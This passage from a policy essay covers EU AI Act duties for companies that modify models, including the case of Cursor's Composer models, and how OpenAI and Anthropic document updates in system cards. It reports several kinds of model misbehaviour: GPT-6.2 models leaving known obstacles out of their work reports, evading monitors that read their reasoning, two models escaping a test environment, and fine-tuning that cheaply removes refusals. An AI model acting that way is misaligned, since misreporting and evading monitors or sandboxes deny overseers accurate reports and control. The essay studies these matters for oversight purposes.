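If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. The compute used to adjust the weights counts under both definitions. The compute used to generate the attempts that the developer scores and trains on almost certainly belongs in the cumulative count, because it contributes to capabilities and closely resembles generating private synthetic data. Under the narrower definition, a company could argue that generating attempts doesn't change any weights, but the Commission could reply that the model would have nothing to learn from without them. A company that would exceed one third only by including this compute should ask the AI Office or include it.

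### Three worked cases

The cases below are invented. The light fine-tune uses the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example.

| Case | Original | Modification | Threshold | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune | 6.3×10^24 | 1.26×10^23 (2%) | 2.1×10^24 | No |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | 3×10^25, systemic-risk | 1.23×10^25 (41%) | 10^25 | Yes, of a systemic-risk model |
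| The same light fine-tune, with no figure for the original | Unknown, not systemic-risk | 1.26×10^23 | 3.3×10^22, if no estimate is possible | Yes, if the fallback applies |

In the light fine-tune, the company trains all 70 billion parameters on another 300 billion tokens. Because the model's size doesn't change, the compute ratio equals the token ratio, which is 300 billion to 15 trillion, or 2%. The company would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the one-third threshold. Most fine-tunes are far smaller than this one. A company that trained on 100 million tokens of its own documents would use less than 0.001% of the original compute.

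For the heavy reinforcement learning, the company runs 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days at 12% utilisation. If three quarters of the operations go into generating attempts, the total without them would be about 3.1×10^24, only 10% of the original model's training compute. But the original is a systemic-risk model, so the cumulative count applies and the company should include the attempts.

In the last case, the 2% fine-tune is nearly four times the fallback figure, so an otherwise exempt company would become a provider just because it didn't know the original model's training compute. It can probably avoid this. It has the weights, so it can count the parameters, and if the original's training-data summary puts the text in the top category, above 10 trillion tokens, training the original took at least 4.2×10^24 FLOP. The fine-tune then used at most 3% of the original's compute. This minimum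 isn't an estimate accurate to within 30%, but it shows that the fine-tune is below the one-third threshold, so the Commission would have little reason to insist on the fallback. The company is more likely to be treated as a provider if the original has no summary, which can still happen for models that went on the market before August 2025.

The guidelines don't cover modifications made in stages. If a company uses 20% of the original compute in March and another 20% in September, each round is below a third but the two together are above it. The safer approach is to add up all the compute used since the original weights, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by dividing its training into parts. It's harder to know what to do when two unrelated companies each add 20%, since neither made the whole change.

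### Cursor's Composer models

At least one well-known product appears to far exceed the threshold. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

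Those shares put Cursor's modification at about three times the original model's compute, or nine times the threshold. A modification exceeds the threshold once the base model's share of total compute falls below 75%. Robinson's figure is rough and eWeek reports no counting method, but Cursor would have to have overstated its own training compute about ninefold to be under the threshold. The narrower definition of training compute is unlikely to exclude that much, because the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset as well as reinforcement learning.

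The absolute amounts are harder to estimate. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of them on each token. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, on top of the earlier Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion (Digital Applied, 2026). For both rounds of training, the formula gives about 5.9×10^24 FLOP with the 32 billion active parameters, excluding any post-training by Moonshot. With all 1.04 trillion, it would give 1.9×10^26, more than 30 times as much. The active parameter count is the right one here because the annex offers the formula only for dense models and otherwise counts the operations a model actually performs.

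On this estimate, training the base model took less than the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and Cursor added about 1.8×10^25. The cumulative count includes the training behind reused weights, so Composer 2's total is about 2.3×10^25. Cursor could therefore be the provider of a systemic-risk model even though Moonshot's original wasn't one. Cursor would probably still fall outside California's SB 53, since it used less than 10^26 operations of its own.

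Cursor could argue that Composer 2 isn't general-purpose, because it specialised the model entirely in coding and the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well. But the Commission counts code as text, and Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web as part of its coding work. Offering the model only inside Cursor's own product wouldn't help, because a provider that builds its model into a product on the EU market has put the model on the market too.

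None of this shows that Cursor has failed to meet a duty. Most of the documents would go to the AI Office, and the only one outsiders could look for is a public summary of the data Cursor added.

The pattern continued with Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model starts from the same Kimi checkpoint and uses 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that a launch graphic attributed about 85% of the total compute to Cursor's additional training, which would be almost six times the compute used for the base model. Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The one-third threshold won't apply to that model because Cursor won't be modifying someone else's.

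### What a modifier has to produce

If the modified model doesn't carry systemic risk, the duties cover only the modification. Instead of writing a complete set of technical documentation, the company can add a description of its changes and the new data it used to the original developer's documentation. Its public training-data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the data it added. A company based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative. The exemption for free and open-source models also applies.

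Readers need to know which model was modified for this limited documentation to be useful. For example, a customer would learn little about Cursor's finished model from a summary of the data Cursor added unless the summary also named Kimi K2.5.

A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission doesn't limit these duties to the modification. It reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change by another company will affect the risks, so the company that made the change has to assess them.

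The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks, as an original developer must. In the reinforcement learning case, the company would report the compute to two significant figures, 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and explain how it arrived at the number. It can argue for an exemption, as an original developer can, but it can't cite its safeguards as grounds, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

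A company whose modification falls below the threshold doesn't have to produce documentation as a model provider, but it may still have duties for the product it builds. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose changes result in a high-risk AI system may become the provider of that system. That test depends on what the product is for, not on training compute.

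### Why the Commission chose a high, simple threshold

The Commission wanted to avoid burdening most companies that adapt models. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many EU businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and shouldn't be "unduly burdened" for small changes. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. The Commission expects more to meet it as companies spend more compute on modifications, and describes the threshold as primarily forward-looking.

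Compute is also practical because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which a company can estimate without running any tests. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that a developer can estimate compute before training and that outsiders can check it without seeing confidential details of the model.

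The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed threshold would cover modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. This is a good argument for adjusting the threshold to the number of parameters, but the Commission adjusts it to the original model's total training compute, which also depends on how much data the original was trained on. For example, if two models each have 70 billion parameters, but one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, training either on another trillion tokens takes the same compute. That is 50% of the first model's original compute but under 7% of the second's, so a company that does this becomes a provider only if it modifies the first model.

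Because the threshold is relative, it also rises as frontier models use more training compute. If the original model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier could use another 9×10^25 FLOP, nine times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and still have no obligations as a model provider.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced models. This would also raise the fallback for modifiers of systemic-risk models from 3.3×10^24 to 3.3×10^25, because the guidelines define the fallback as a third of whatever threshold is in force.

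### How much a small run can change

Compute is a weak guide to what a modification does. Erben and colleagues find that it predicts how well a model does in pretraining and, more loosely, its average score over many tasks, but doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task. They note that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can substantially improve specific capabilities with comparatively little compute. Those capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, may be what regulators worry about. CERRE (2025), a think tank, also questions whether compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for judging a model's risk.

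Safety training can be even easier to change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites experiments on this. Gade and colleagues cheaply removed the safety fine-tuning from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. Davidson and colleagues found that developers can also improve a model's capabilities significantly without expensive retraining.

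These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than today's, so they don't show how easily someone could do the same to a current model. But small fine-tuning runs use far less compute than the threshold. To reach even the lowest figure in the guidelines, 3.3×10^22 FLOP, a company would have to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 430 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would use about one forty-thousandth of that compute.

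Technology's Legal Edge describes similar effects in ordinary commercial work, where institutions that fine-tuned open-weight models quickly and materially changed the models' capabilities, even with datasets that weren't particularly large. It gives no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

The threshold can also be too strict. A company could use more than a third of the original compute to teach a model a little-used language and leave its dangerous capabilities unchanged. The company would still become a provider, although its documents would at least record a large amount of new training data. The threshold fails more seriously when a company removes a model's refusals with almost no compute and doesn't have to produce any documents.

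### Comparing behaviour instead

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. The Joint Research Centre published their study and the one by Erben and colleagues in a collection of six, which the European Commission (2025) announced that October, after the guidelines came out. The study represents the authors' views, not the Commission's.

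Their preferred method gives the original and modified models scores in four broad areas of cognitive ability, then adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If d exceeds a set limit, the modified model is a new model, or at least meets one condition for being one. The paper also considers using only the largest single change, but a sum keeps better track of successive modifications. Suppose the limit is 1.5, and a company raises one ability by 0.8 and later raises another by 0.8. The sum is then 1.6, which exceeds the limit, while the largest change is still 0.8.

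An alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question. The authors suggest an existing measure called CAPA, which adjusts for how often two models of that accuracy would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 80% of questions and chance alone would produce 60% agreement, the score is 0.5. Complete agreement scores 1, and a low score suggests a different model. This method can find narrow changes that broad ability scores miss, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. The paper favors ability scores because generality defines a general-purpose model.

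Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it to policymakers to set a limit for each method, which would require data on how many modified models each possible limit would catch.

Testing every modified model could be a burden, so the paper also considers indicators that are easier to measure, including cost, compute, and the amount and variety of data. It proposes experiments to find out whether any of these predicts the measured change in behaviour. A regulator would apply one common technique, such as a particular kind of fine-tuning, at different strengths to several models and compare their ability scores before and after. The regulator would set a compute or data threshold for that technique only if the relationship proved reliable. According to the paper, one number is unlikely to work for every technique, partly because some methods of fine-tuning use much less compute than others and removing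 a skill is much easier than adding one. For quantization, where compute isn't a useful measure, the paper suggests looking at how many bits the developer keeps for each weight.

No one has tested the one-third threshold in this way. The Commission states an "expectation" that a modification of this size will bring a significant change, but cites no experiment that supports a third rather than a tenth or a half.

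The behavioural proposal also has a serious gap. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may hardly change its abilities, so d would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave the details to future work. Until someone develops one, their main method would miss the best-documented danger of small fine-tunes, as the compute threshold does.

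A behavioural comparison also can't give much warning. A company can calculate planned compute before training starts, but it can't test the modified model's behaviour until a version exists. Compute would therefore still be useful for early notification, with a behavioural comparison before release to determine whether the company needs new documentation.

The proposal would affect original developers too. The authors think that whether a modification creates a new model shouldn't depend on how the modification came about, and they give the example of a provider building a new version from its previous one. That conflicts with the Commission's lifecycle rule, under which such a version is still the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft was closer to the authors' view, because it would have allowed a developer's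 own modifications to create a new model.

### Who should answer for modifications

Williams and colleagues set out three ways to deal with the risks from modified models. Regulators could place duties on the modifiers, require original developers to guard against harmful modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

Placing duties directly on modifiers puts responsibility on the company that knows what it changed. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and many lack the information about the original model needed to assess its risks. Original developers are fewer and better funded, and can restrict what customers do through an API. But they can't foresee every modification, and strict rules might lead them to forbid harmless ones. They also have much less control once they release the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

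The paper recommends voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and some duties for original developers. Where modifiers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level, it would add targeted duties for them. The EU threshold is targeted in the sense that it exempts nearly everyone, but it selects companies by how much compute they use rather than how much risk they add.

The Commission could bring the two closer together without a new law by keeping the one-third threshold and listing a few changes that count at any amount of compute, such as training a systemic-risk model to comply with requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. Its first step already refers to a significant change in systemic risk, and it has said that its approach may change as technology and the market develop. Such a list would give responsible companies a clear answer, but it would do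 little about anonymous modifiers who do not intend to document anything.

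## Deciding whether to publish a system card addendum

When no law requires a document for an update, the developer decides what to publish about the update's safety. Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have variously published full system cards, short addenda and brief release notes, and OpenAI has released at least one model without a card of its own.

The table lists 21 of their announced releases. The last column covers tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. An asterisk marks a release whose date comes from its card, and a dash means the table doesn't answer that question.

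| Release | Released | Document | Type | Dangerous-capability tests rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | Addendum | A smaller set |
| GPT-5 Instant, October update | 3 Oct 2025 | 27 Oct 2025 | Addendum | None reported |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 12 Nov 2025 | Addendum | Cyber and self-improvement, without scores |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025* | 11 Dec 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card | — |
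| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 Dec 2025* | 18 Dec 2025 | Addendum | — |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 Mar 2026 | 5 Mar 2026 | Full card | New High rating for cyber |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | None of its own | None | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026* | 5 May 2026 | Full card | New High ratings for cyber and biology |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026* | 9 June 2026 | Full card | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2026; scores on 6 Aug | Release note, then scores in a later card | — |
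| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026, to selected organisations | — | Full card | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026* | 30 June 2026 | Full card | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026* | 24 July 2026 | Full card | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August update | 6 Aug 2026 | 6 Aug 2026 | Full card | Biology and cyber, but not self-improvement |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sept 2026* | 1 Sept 2026 | Full card | Yes |
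| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026* | 3 Sept 2026 | Full card | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | 7 Oct 2026* | 7 Oct 2026 | Update document | — |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 Oct 2026* | 26 Oct 2026 | Addendum | — |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 30 Oct 2026* | 30 Oct 2026 | Addendum | Biology at least |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | By 11 Nov 2026 | Full card | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 Nov 2026 | 17 Nov 2026 | Full card | Yes |

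Most of the dates come from the documents themselves. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) records the June update, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the date of the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table shows what kind of document followed each release and, in rows without an asterisk, how quickly. It doesn't cover Google, Meta or xAI, which may have published documents too, so it can't be used to rank the five companies. "None reported" means the developer published no results, though it may have run the tests. The table also leaves out unannounced updates.

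### New and inherited results in OpenAI's 2025 documents

Almost every result in the October 2025 addendum is new. OpenAI ran the same tests on the August version of GPT-5 Instant and the version it deployed on 3 October, and reported the share of answers that complied with its policies. That share rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance. OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

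OpenAI also ran tests unrelated to distress, which is useful because training for one purpose can change other behaviour. The new version did better in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content and resisted more jailbreaks. But its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, which an addendum limited to the purpose of the update would not have reported.

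The addendum has no results for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, and OpenAI didn't say in it that GPT-5's severe-risk ratings still applied. An update meant to improve answers to people in distress probably didn't make the model better at cyberattacks, but OpenAI could have explained that in a sentence.

The 24-day delay after users got the new version is harder to defend. OpenAI published the addendum together with a blog post about the work, so it seems to have timed the addendum to the publicity.

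OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 addendum on launch day, with new scores from its ordinary safety tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking in ten of the 13 categories, higher in two and the same in one. OpenAI called the models' performance comparable, while acknowledging "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. On sexual content involving minors, the score fell from 0.953 to 0.901, so the failure rate on these hard prompts roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 9.9%. The addendum doesn't give the number of prompts or a margin of error for these tests, so readers can't tell how much of the change is chance.

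On severe risks, OpenAI kept the biology and chemistry rating from GPT-5 and reported no new test to support it. It also reported no scores to support its conclusions on cybersecurity and self-improvement.

Readers can't compare scores across the two addenda, even though they appeared 16 days apart. The same August version of GPT-5 Instant scores 0.507 on emotional reliance in the first and 0.688 in the second. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. A developer therefore needs to retest the old version alongside the new one to compare them, as OpenAI did both times.

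OpenAI described GPT-5.2's safeguards as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 documents. The GPT-5.1 addendum had already described that model's safeguards as largely the same as GPT-5's. Someone who wants to know what protects GPT-5.2 has to read three documents and still can't tell what differs. A week later, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version with much stronger cyber capabilities. The addendum sets out safeguards for the new model itself, including training against harmful tasks and prompt injection.

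### Skipping a test and explaining why

OpenAI handled inherited results better in its August 2026 document on GPT-5.6, because it gave a reason for each test it skipped. For example, it uses a majority rule to interpret its three biology tests for the Critical level, the highest in its framework. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.27% on predicting which proteins bind, against a threshold of 30%, and 12.55% on designing DNA sequences, against a threshold of 90%. Because both scores were below their thresholds, the third test couldn't change the outcome, so OpenAI didn't run it.

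The reason for skipping the self-improvement tests is weaker. OpenAI wrote that the August version had similar capabilities to the July version "across several intelligence evaluations", and the July version was below High. Similar general scores make a large jump in one skill less likely but don't rule it out.

OpenAI ran the cyber tests on near-final versions, as it had for GPT-5.1. This time it also said it had done no further training to advance cyber capabilities between those versions and the final ones, and it published the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.3% of the simulated network attacks it attempted, compared with 92.3% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

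| | October 2025 addendum | GPT-5.1 addendum | GPT-5.6 August document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety scores | New | New | New |
| Biology | Not covered | Rating carried over | New tests, one skipped with a reason |
| Cyber | Not covered | New tests, no scores | New tests with scores |
| Self-improvement | Not covered | New tests, no scores | Rating carried over with a reason |
| Safeguards | Not covered | Largely those of GPT-5 | Those of the July models |

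### Full cards for point releases

GPT-6.2 Astra is numbered like a modest update, but Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day, with separate evaluations for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

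The new tests mattered because one rating changed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released externally that meets its High threshold for self-improvement. If OpenAI had instead carried over GPT-6 Astra's ratings in an addendum, as it did with the biology rating for GPT-5.1, it would have missed the change.

The card also covers ways the new models got worse. They were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they resisted jailbreaks less well, and it then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer that checked only for capability gains would have missed these problems.

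Anthropic also presented Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as upgrades. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The system card has new biology and cyber sections and a METR report on the model's capabilities (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

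Anthropic has also published full cards for models that were not its most capable. Claude Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier", according to its *System Card* (2026), but Anthropic still tested its risks in several areas and found that its alignment risk was very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Claude Opus 5 also has a full *System Card* (2026), although it was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Counting the three Fable cards, Anthropic published at least five full cards between June and November 2026.

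### Missing and late cards

OpenAI and Google drew criticism in 2025 for missing or late system cards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing it as experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. People outside the companies could already use both models, and neither label made them safer to use, although both companies had a point, since OpenAI had more capable models and Google was still testing its own.

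xAI gave no reason for releasing Grok 4 without a card that July. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run dangerous-capability tests but didn't provide the results. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, xAI had joined other developers in promising to disclose models' capabilities and the results of risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". xAI published a card in August.

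Soon after launching Grok 4, xAI changed the model's prompts after finding that it searched for Elon Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. A system card would have shown whether xAI had looked for such behaviour, though it might not have included a warning about this case.

The clearest case since SB 53 took effect is GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. It says that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI released Pro without any safety tests, and argues that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.2 Pro.

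OpenAI had explained a similar choice in the GPT-5 card in August 2025. It wrote that the Pro version was the same model with more parallel computing per answer, so the ordinary version's safety results were "strong proxies" for Pro's. That is reasonable for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but less so for tests of capabilities. If a model succeeds at a task in 30% of independent attempts, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 94% of the time. The system still has to select the successful attempt, so the real gain is usually smaller, but a developer should measure it.

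Later evidence gives OpenAI's argument some support. In the August 2026 document, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% on the DNA design test and plain GPT-5.5 scored 13.8%, while both scored close to zero on protein binding. These are only two tests, and neither involves cyberattacks. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to published documents, shows that OpenAI extended the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April to cover safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API.

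Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, made a fair request about o3-pro, which also had no system card. He argued that if a company skips a full assessment because it expects similar results or has better uses for the time, it should say so.

OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 are less clear-cut cases. The company published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) at launch on 5 May. The May update was meant to make answers easier to read and use fewer bullet points, according to release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. For June, Tech Dev Notes lists better handling of complex instructions, local shopping results and less formulaic formatting.

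Safety behaviour had changed as well, as OpenAI's August document shows:

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

Most of these changes are improvements, so OpenAI had little reason to hide them. But OpenAI published the August document 43 days after the June update, on the day it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, so the scores came too late to help anyone decide whether to rely on the updated model.

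### Whether practice changed after SB 53

OpenAI's documents changed between late 2025 and late 2026, though it's hard to say how much California's SB 53 influenced the change. The best evidence of its influence is a footnote in the August 2026 document that lists OpenAI's website, a way to contact support, a link to the supported languages, and the model's usage policies. The document also gives the release date, so it covers at least five of the seven facts the law requires. The October 2025 and GPT-5.1 addenda have no such footnote. By August 2026, OpenAI was apparently writing at least some update documents so that they could also serve as California's transparency report.

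OpenAI now tests for more kinds of misbehaviour than in its 2025 addenda, which cover disallowed content, jailbreaks and images. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, adds tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users or exploits a weakness planted as a trap. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes many of the same tests for an update that kept the models' names, and OpenAI published another addendum on 29 October for a further GPT-6 Luna update. An addendum can also be long and detailed. *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology and chemistry evaluations for a life-sciences model.

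SB 53 doesn't require alignment tests, so it can't fully explain this growth. The models had also become much more capable, and two of OpenAI's had broken out of a test environment that July. In November 2025, OpenAI saw no plausible chance that GPT-5.1 would reach High in cybersecurity. A year later, it rated GPT-6.2 Critical. The EU's enforcement powers also took effect in August 2026.

Anthropic published an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 and later published full system cards for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The Fable releases were larger upgrades, so the comparison doesn't isolate SB 53's effect. OpenAI didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro in a system card in March 2026, which suggests that SB 53 didn't change its practice as soon as the law took effect.

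### Voluntary rules for retesting

Some companies' written policies specify when an update needs new dangerous-capability tests. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. A model met that condition after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

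Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in training methods. If a developer triples its compute and its new methods need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold and the model needs a full assessment. If the developer adds 10% more compute with the same methods, effective compute rises by only 10%. The time limit was useful because it covered developers that made many small changes.

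Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition compared with Opus 4, which it had released less than three months earlier. It published an addendum anyway, with a smaller set of dangerous-capability tests that the policy didn't require. This is a sensible way to handle a small update, because the tests help check whether the update really is small.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, had a similar rule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set no numerical thresholds and instead covered incremental updates with unexpectedly significant capability gains, and changes in deployment that made an earlier assessment no longer reasonably applicable. This is more flexible, but a company has to run at least some tests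 to know whether a gain is unexpectedly large.

All of these rules focus mainly on capability, so a developer can follow them and still miss an update that makes a model easier to jailbreak. Developers can also easily break the rules without consequences. The Information reported that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 in violation of the safety policy it had published that same month. Zach Stein-Perlman, head of AI Lab Watch, the watchdog that spotted the violation, accused xAI of breaking the policy and "trying to do so quietly".

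The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, but concludes that these have "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. A retesting rule is similarly weak if the team that wants to ship an update also decides whether the update is large enough to test.

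### Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy, under which it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report gives the company's overall case that the risks from its models are acceptable, including its safeguards and the threats it has considered, whereas a system card describes one release.

The cards then build on the latest report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 ties its alignment-risk rating to the August 2026 Risk Report. The Fable 5.2 card likewise presents its alignment risk as a "delta", or change, from an earlier assessment. This saves Anthropic from rewriting a long argument for every release and helps readers find what is new.

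A periodic report can also cover changes that are individually too small for a card, such as ten minor updates that together weaken a safeguard. And it gives the company a deadline that doesn't depend on whether anyone considers a particular update important.

The main drawback is delay. If a developer publishes a report on 1 August and an update on 2 August, users might wait until February for a full discussion of the new version. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 within about three months of the August report, so the report's argument, written before either release, had to support both, with adjustments. That works only if each card explains which of the report's assumptions still hold. If the report relied on the model lacking a capability that the update has, a short description of the changes is no longer enough.

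### Choosing between the documents

Developers should run a short round of tests before deciding what documentation to publish, because the purpose of an update is a poor predictor of its effects. The May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant were about style, according to the release notes, but they changed several safety scores by more than ten points. A developer could run its ordinary safety tests and a few quick biology and cyber tests on both the old and new versions.

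If no score changes by more than the margin of error, a release note is enough, preferably with a link to the scores. A note is also a good place to record a new system prompt or a shorter thinking time. But a developer shouldn't use a note for a change in safeguards, even if the model itself stays the same.

An addendum suits an update that changes ordinary safety scores but leaves the severe-risk ratings and safeguards unchanged. It is quick to write and easy to read, as the three-page October 2025 addendum shows. Because an addendum relies on the earlier card being accurate, a developer should check that card first. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists corrections made within two days of publication.

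A full card is the better choice if a severe-risk rating might have changed, if the developer has replaced important safeguards, or if readers would otherwise need several older documents to understand the new one. The drawback is repetition. *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade*, a review of that model, criticizes incremental upgrades for often coming with "mostly duplicative system cards". Repetition wastes readers' time and can bury a real regression deep in the document. A developer can avoid much of this by opening the card with a list of what changed, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2.

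A periodic report makes sense for a company that updates its models every few weeks, but it should supplement the other documents. Users need to know about a regression when they get the new version, rather than at the end of the quarter.

The developer should publish its chosen document by the time users get the update. Anthropic proposed this timing for system cards in its 2025 transparency framework. If some tests take longer, the developer can publish the available results on release day and state when the rest will follow.

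### Signs of an inadequate addendum

Someone judging an addendum can look for these problems:

- The developer published it after users already had the update and didn't explain the delay.
- It covers only the behaviour that the update was supposed to improve.
- It gives scores for the new version but not for the old one on the same tests.
- It gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so a regression could be noise.
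- It keeps an earlier severe-risk rating without explaining why the rating still applies.
- It relies on tests of a near-final version without stating what changed afterwards.
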